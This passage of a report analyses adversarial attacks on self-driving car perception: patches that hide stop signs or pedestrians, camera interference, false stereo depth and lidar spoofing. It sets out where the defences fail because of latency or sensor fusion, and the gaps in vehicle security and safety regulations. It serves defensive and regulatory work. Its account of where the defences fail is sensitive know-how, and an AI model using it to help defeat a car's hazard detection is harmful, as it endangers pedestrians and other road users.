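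Wu and colleagues tested the effect on braking in a simulator. The car approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and began braking once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed over half, even when the researchers weakened the pattern by partly matching its brightness to the surroundings. With either version of the defence, the car missed no stops up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with the continuous version but occasionally missed one with the on-demand version, because there were too few frames to start tracking the sign and then detect that it had vanished.

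These runs assumed 20 perception updates a second for both versions, nearly four times what the continuous version achieved on the Jetson. When Wu and colleagues lowered the update rate in a further test, the continuous version still missed no stops at 40 km/h with only five updates a second, while the on-demand version missed more stops at five to ten. However, the test changed only how often results arrived and apparently did not include the extra time each would take to compute.

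That extra time matters most when a hazard is close ahead. On the Jetson, the original detector takes about 15 ms per image and the continuous version about 185 ms. In the example with the pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car at 30 mph, the undefended car stops in time if there is no attack, but the extra 170 ms makes the defended car hit the pedestrian at 3.9 m/s. If the defended car waits for three detections before braking, as in the simulated stops, the detections take 0.56 s and the car hits the pedestrian at 5.4 m/s, even if the brakes then act instantly.

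If a pedestrian is wearing an effective patch, the slow defence is still better than none, because the undefended car may not brake at all. But the delay affects every pedestrian, and very few of them will be wearing a patch. A faster computer, several computers running the detectors in parallel, or a smaller ensemble would reduce the delay. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, an ensemble of four detectors takes 6.2 times as long as the original, or about 93 ms on the Jetson, but it protects their main detector less well than a larger ensemble does.

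### When there is no track to lose

The on-demand version largely avoids this cost, but it starts only when the tracker loses an object. If a patched pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector never finds them, there is no track to lose, so the defence stays off. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect it to be rare, because patches seldom work in every frame and a single detection can be enough to start a track.

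The defence responds only after the detector has found an object once and then missed it three times. That is reasonable for a stop sign, which the car approaches over many frames. But with a pedestrian 20 m ahead, a car at 30 mph has only about seven frames before it must brake. If a patch hides the pedestrian in 78% of frames, as the outdoor patch hid the sign at 12 to 8 m, and the frames are independent, the detector finds the pedestrian at least once in 82% of cases. To leave room for three misses, the first detection must come within the first four frames, which happens in only 63% of cases. The generated detectors then still need time to run.

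Triggering the defence after one miss instead of three would save 0.1 s at 20 frames a second. In the outdoor test, this change lowered the attack's success rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, but ordinary brief misses then triggered the defence almost every time. It would not help with a pedestrian whom the detector had never found.

Wu and colleagues suggest running the full ensemble at regular intervals as a fallback. One check a second would take up about a fifth of the Jetson's computing time. On average, the next check would start half a second after a pedestrian appeared and take another 0.2 s to produce a result. A car at 30 mph travels 9.4 m in that time, which leaves 10.6 m of the original 20 m, but it needs 15 m to brake. More frequent checks would shorten the delay, but they would take up nearly as much computing time as the continuous version.

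### Detecting interference with an end-to-end model

An end-to-end driving model may have no tracks or boxes to compare, so a defence has to look for inconsistencies in the images. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compare the overlapping views from three cameras, and each camera's current frame with its previous one. If something corrupts the images, the views may no longer match.

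They tested it in the simulator CARLA against three attacks. The first uses sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. The second uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. The third digitally adds faint traces of objects that are not there. They scored two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, out of 100, and the score fell with every collision, traffic violation or unfinished part of the route. Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced them to 36 and 70. These scores come from a single route, and some attacks did less harm when they were stronger or more frequent, so small differences mean little.

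The detection network correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks. It took 0.16 ms per sample on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels 2 mm in that time. But the network was trained on examples of the same three attacks, from a different route in the same simulator. Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, although they argue that sound or interference precise enough to evade it would be hard to produce.

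None of the 1,780 normal samples triggered a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17% (at 95% confidence). At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this would add further delay.

This defence is much better suited to interference with the camera than to a printed patch. A patch on a pedestrian's shirt is a real object, so it looks consistent from two cameras and from one frame to the next. The network also only raises an alarm and does not recover what the driving model missed. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop, but they have not yet built or tested this. It could help with a hidden pedestrian if the car began to brake at once.

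### Suppressing false stereo depth

Stereo cameras allow another consistency check, because the software can measure how well the two images match. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used repeating patterns to make obstacles appear too near or too far, and found existing defences ineffective. They propose using the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false distances.

The attack works because several positions on a striped surface match almost equally well. A car can treat such a near-tie as a warning that the distance may be wrong, but it cannot tell from the tie which match is right. If it discards the distance, it still needs another way to locate the obstacle. A fence or a row of railings could presumably trigger the same warning without an attacker.

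*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* recommends lidar because it measures distance directly and can correct errors in the camera's estimate. But how the software combines the two matters. The systems that Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked included one that already combined stereo images with lidar.

### What a second kind of sensor can stop

A printed patch, a projected pattern or a scratched lens affects only the camera, so lidar and radar can still detect a pedestrian. Against these attacks, a second type of sensor has a clear advantage over every defence that works on the camera image alone, because it does not have to recognise the pattern and can detect a hazard that the camera never detected.

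Whether the car benefits depends on how it combines the sensors. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges the sensors' data before detection, from late fusion, which merges separate lists of detected objects. Suppose a late-fusion system misses an object with probability p in the camera and q in the lidar, and the misses are independent. If a detection from either sensor is enough, the probability of missing the object is

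P(either is enough) = pq

If both sensors must agree, it is

P(both must agree) = p + q − pq

If a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera 90% of the time and the lidar misses 5% of pedestrians, a system that accepts an object when either sensor reports it misses 4.5% of pedestrians, while a system that requires both sensors to report it misses 90.5%. Accepting reports from either sensor also means accepting every false object that either one reports, so a designer who wants to avoid needless braking has a reason to require both, which leaves the car exposed to hiding attacks.

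Early fusion has no such explicit rule, and the network may not learn to rely on the sensor that is still working. Transfuser uses both lidar and cameras, but its driving score collapsed when Sahu and colleagues blurred only the cameras. They attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to a separate safety controller that restricts its actions. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time on the normal route.

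Fusion gives much less protection against an object whose shape has changed, such as the cone that neither camera nor lidar detected. Cao and colleagues tested other defences against this attack. With the best cleaning method, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The success rate was 69% after retraining one of the camera networks on altered objects, and 95% after a quick form of adversarial training. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions on the car, to make the attack harder to compute. They do not expect this to solve the problem completely, because a change of shape can affect radar too.

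An attacker can also interfere with each sensor separately, for example by using lasers to create false lidar points. Khan and colleagues concluded in an April 2026 review that current checks between sensors are insufficient against coordinated attacks. In 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed, researchers proposed defences involving fusion, often without evidence that these would stop the attack in question. Researchers attacked a fused system in only seven studies.

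The review's own demonstration does not fully support this conclusion. A pedestrian was pasted into a recorded camera image, and matching points were added to the lidar data. The detector then reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. This is a single example of an appearing attack, and it did not involve the difficulties of producing the false signals on a road. The review lists the detector, PointPillars, among those that use lidar alone, so it is unclear whether the camera image contributed anything.

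The review is more convincing about what researchers have left untested. A car needs a rule for when the lidar detects a solid object but the camera system detects an empty road, and few experiments show what existing systems do then. If a pedestrian has just stepped out, waiting for the camera system to confirm the lidar's detection would delay braking by a few tenths of a second, which is long enough for a patch attack to succeed. Braking on the lidar detection alone would avoid that delay but cause some unnecessary stops.

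## What safety and security rules require to be tested

As of December 5, 2026, apparently no binding rule in the EU or the US requires carmakers to test whether their cars still detect a hazard disguised with an adversarial pattern. Some rules are broad enough for an approval authority to ask about it.

The main security rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. Manufacturers commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet it. Among the safety rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and FMVSS 127 is the US standard for automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26, will cover automated driving more widely. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary safety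 standards, and the EU AI Act is a general law on AI.

| Rule | Scope | Binding? | Evidence required | Names adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of nearly all road vehicles | Yes, where countries apply it | Certified management system, risk assessment, tests | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | No | Threat analysis and risk assessment | Sets no test for them |
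| ISO 21448 | Hazards from performance limits, without a fault | No | Analysis and tests of conditions that trigger errors | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | No | Safety argument backed by data and tests | Sets no test for them |
| EU 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Yes, in the EU | Safety documentation and tests | Not in the 2022 text |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Automated driving systems | Not yet | Safety management, safety case, tests, monitoring | Apparently not |
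| FMVSS 127 | Emergency braking in light vehicles | Yes, in the US, with a 2029 deadline | Track tests with dummies | No |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | Mostly not for vehicles | Depends on the risk class | Yes |

### Security rules and the car's electronics

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored any threat on the regulation's list. The EU has required this of every new vehicle since July 2024, while Great Britain began in June 2026 and so far requires it only of new vehicle types,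 according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne.

The list of threats mostly covers servers, wireless links, software updates and connections such as USB ports. It doesn't mention cameras, road signs or adversarial patterns. The two closest entries concern sensors. The first is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", for which the listed remedy is security controls on systems with remote access. The second is falsifying what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor, for which the remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither remedy would protect against an adversarial pattern on a shirt, because the camera that records it is working normally.

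Gao's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, which was supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, concludes that the regulation covers such attacks only to a limited extent. Gao finds similar gaps in ISO/SAE 21434, the EU rule for fully automated vehicles and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, although Regulation 157 sets minimum detection ranges for sensors. But Gao cites only the entry on interference, and the magnet example weakens the argument. Someone who uses a magnet needs to reach the car, but they change what the sensor measures, much as a patch does, without breaking into the car's software.

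Regulation 155 also requires makers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another remedy if the listed one is not sufficient. For attacks that manipulate sensor data, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources, which is the principle behind checking a camera against lidar. *UN R155* (2022), on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, records a 2022 workshop where regulators concluded that the risk assessment matters most and that the list should not become a checklist. On that reading, a maker that never considers adversarial patterns has not done its assessment properly.

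Much then depends on how the maker rates the risk, which under ISO/SAE 21434 combines the severity of the harm with the feasibility of the attack. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill them, so the severity is the highest possible. Feasibility is harder to judge. One method in the standard rates it by how the attacker reaches the target, from high for attacks over a network to very low for attacks that need physical access. This method suits hacking, but it is unclear where an adversarial poster beside the road belongs on that scale.

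A maker could also support a low rating by citing the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, in which published attacks rarely hid signs from production cars. Those tests were slow drives towards signs, so they are poor grounds for a low rating where pedestrians are concerned. But if the authority accepts the rating, it has little reason to include the attack in its sample.

Authorities have mostly focused on intrusion. In a risk assessment of connected and automated vehicles, the NIS Cooperation Group (2026), a body of EU cybersecurity authorities, lists among the top risks that a government could pressure suppliers to hide malicious hardware or software in cars.

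US guidance is more explicit about roadside attacks. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidelines, reproduced in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, advise manufacturers to consider road sign modification, camera blinding and "excitation of machine learning false positives", which means making the car detect objects that aren't there. Security rules can therefore go beyond the car's electronics and treat an altered sign as an attack on its sensors. However, the guidelines are voluntary, and none of their examples involves a car failing to detect a real pedestrian or obstacle.

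### Safety rules and foreseeable conditions

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as low sun that hides a vehicle from the camera. The maker looks for conditions that trigger these hazards, tests the car in them and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which are left to security engineers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of safety work to neural networks and their training data, but leaves the choice of suitable robustness tests to the maker.

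Regulation 155 does not require carmakers to follow ISO/SAE 21434. A footnote lists it, along with an early version of ISO 21448, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. The people who assess a car's cybersecurity should therefore also know something about performance limits, so the two subjects are less strictly divided than the standards suggest.

The EU rule for fully automated vehicles covers shuttles and taxis in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes, and automated parking. Its cybersecurity clause requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation 155. Its safety clauses cover missed detections, fog, shadows, sunlight, and foreseeable misuse or mistakes by occupants and other road users. The car must detect pedestrians, wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo, and must brake or steer to avoid an obstacle that appears suddenly. (This is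 the 2022 text. The current version dates from March 24, 2026.)

Under a literal reading, a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in a patterned shirt violates these requirements, whatever the reason. A manufacturer could argue that it only has to prevent "reasonably foreseeable collisions", and that sabotage is neither misuse nor a mistake by a road user. Researchers have been publishing attacks on stop signs since 2017, so such attacks are hard to call unforeseeable, but the text leaves it unclear whether manufacturers must prevent the collisions they cause.

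The way the rule measures risk creates another difficulty. As a guide, the European Commission suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. If a car encounters λ attacks an hour and each one kills somebody with probability p, then attacks alone must satisfy

λp ≤ 10⁻⁷

With p = 0.1, a car can encounter at most one attack per million hours and still meet the target. Attacks are probably much rarer than that today, so a maker could meet the target without any defence. But the attack rate λ can change much faster than the frequency of fog. An attacker who finds a pattern that works can put it up at a busy crossing, where hundreds of cars pass it every day.

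The rule would not help investigators much after such a crash. The car must record events such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, along with the time, place and reason, but it does not have to record camera images. Regulation 155 requires data for analysing cyber-attacks, but whether a maker stores images for that purpose probably depends on whether it regards a printed pattern as a cyber-attack.

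### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object, and the regulation will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation 26 also involves the US, where makers certify their own cars. Each country must bring it into its own rules before it applies there, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

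Both drafts require a safety management system, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case (a structured argument that the car is safe). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely on these requirements more than on strict tests with pass marks. The maker chooses the scenarios and must explain how they cover "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*). An authority would again have to decide whether an attack is foreseeable.

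GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft guide to the new rules, describes a proposal that ties cybersecurity more closely to the electronics. The proposal would have makers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. It would also delete a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. If a car failed to brake for a pedestrian wearing an adversarial pattern, the maker might not notice. If it did, it would presumably treat the failure as a safety problem rather than a cybersecurity threat.

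Officials are still debating how to assess AI in cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs summaries of papers from autumn 2026. The UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. Japan proposed reviewing whether end-to-end driving models need their own requirements, partly because it is hard to find out why such a model caused an accident. The programme for the next phase includes these models but apparently has no item on adversarial inputs. In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and none of the 15 chapters it has suggested is specifically about cybersecurity.

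The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through makers' internal processes, from data collection to monitoring, which would avoid special tests for each product and new approvals for each updated model. This is a reasonable argument against a fixed adversarial test, because a pattern computed for one version of a network may not work on the next. But a well-run process does not by itself show that a car will detect a disguised pedestrian, so someone still has to test the car.

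### Why the AI Act does not fill the gap

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples". But Article 2 exempts AI in products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15.

The Act instead amended those laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI that serves as a safety component. Carmakers will therefore have to show that their systems resist adversarial examples only if the Commission puts that requirement into a vehicle rule.

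### Testing with a child who runs out

FMVSS 127 includes a test that closely resembles a sudden hazard. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 for cars and light trucks of up to about 4.5 tonnes, and gave most makers until September 1, 2029 to comply. The main US carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, so the deadline may change. Emergency-braking rules elsewhere do not always include pedestrians. For example, the Australian Government (2021) adopted a UN test for collisions between cars but left out its pedestrian target.

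In the US test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h, in daylight, while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The car passes if it does not touch the dummy. Other tests check that the car does not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or a gap between parked cars.

Suppose the parked cars stand 1 m to the side of the approaching car, which is 1.9 m wide, and the dummy runs towards the middle of the approaching car's front. Once in view, the dummy has 1.95 m to run, which takes 1.40 s. A car at 50 km/h, the highest speed in this test, travels 19.5 m in that time. If it starts emergency braking at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, it stops within 17.9 m and passes the test. If a pattern on the dummy's shirt hides the dummy for the first 0.2 s, or four frames at 20 frames a second, the car hits the dummy at 4.1 m/s.

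The existing test cannot reveal this weakness because the standard specifies the dummy's appearance. An adversarial version would need at least three dummies that differ only in their shirts: one plain, one with a random pattern as a control, and one with a computed pattern.

The tester also needs access to the car's network to compute the pattern. Without it, the car might pass only because a pattern computed on another network transferred poorly. Regulation 155 already requires makers to give authorities enough information for their checks, in confidence, and a similar rule could require access to the network. A published pattern would soon stop being useful, because makers could train their networks on it without gaining much protection against other patterns. The tester would therefore have to compute new ones, and would also have to repeat at least part of the test after major software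 updates.

One run per speed would not be enough. A car that fails 10% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 29 runs in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), so testers need 29 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Testing five patterns at three speeds would require 435 runs. Testers could do most of these in simulation if they first showed that the simulated camera records a printed pattern as the real one does.

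For each run, the tester should record when the car first detected the dummy, when it began to brake and how fast it was going at any impact. Recording only the share of frames in which the detector failed would not be enough, since four missed frames at the start can matter more than forty later. The rule would also have to limit the size of the pattern and specify where it may be, for instance on the shirt, on a parked van or on a poster behind the child. It would have to keep the tests for needless braking, because otherwise a car that brakes for almost anything could pass.
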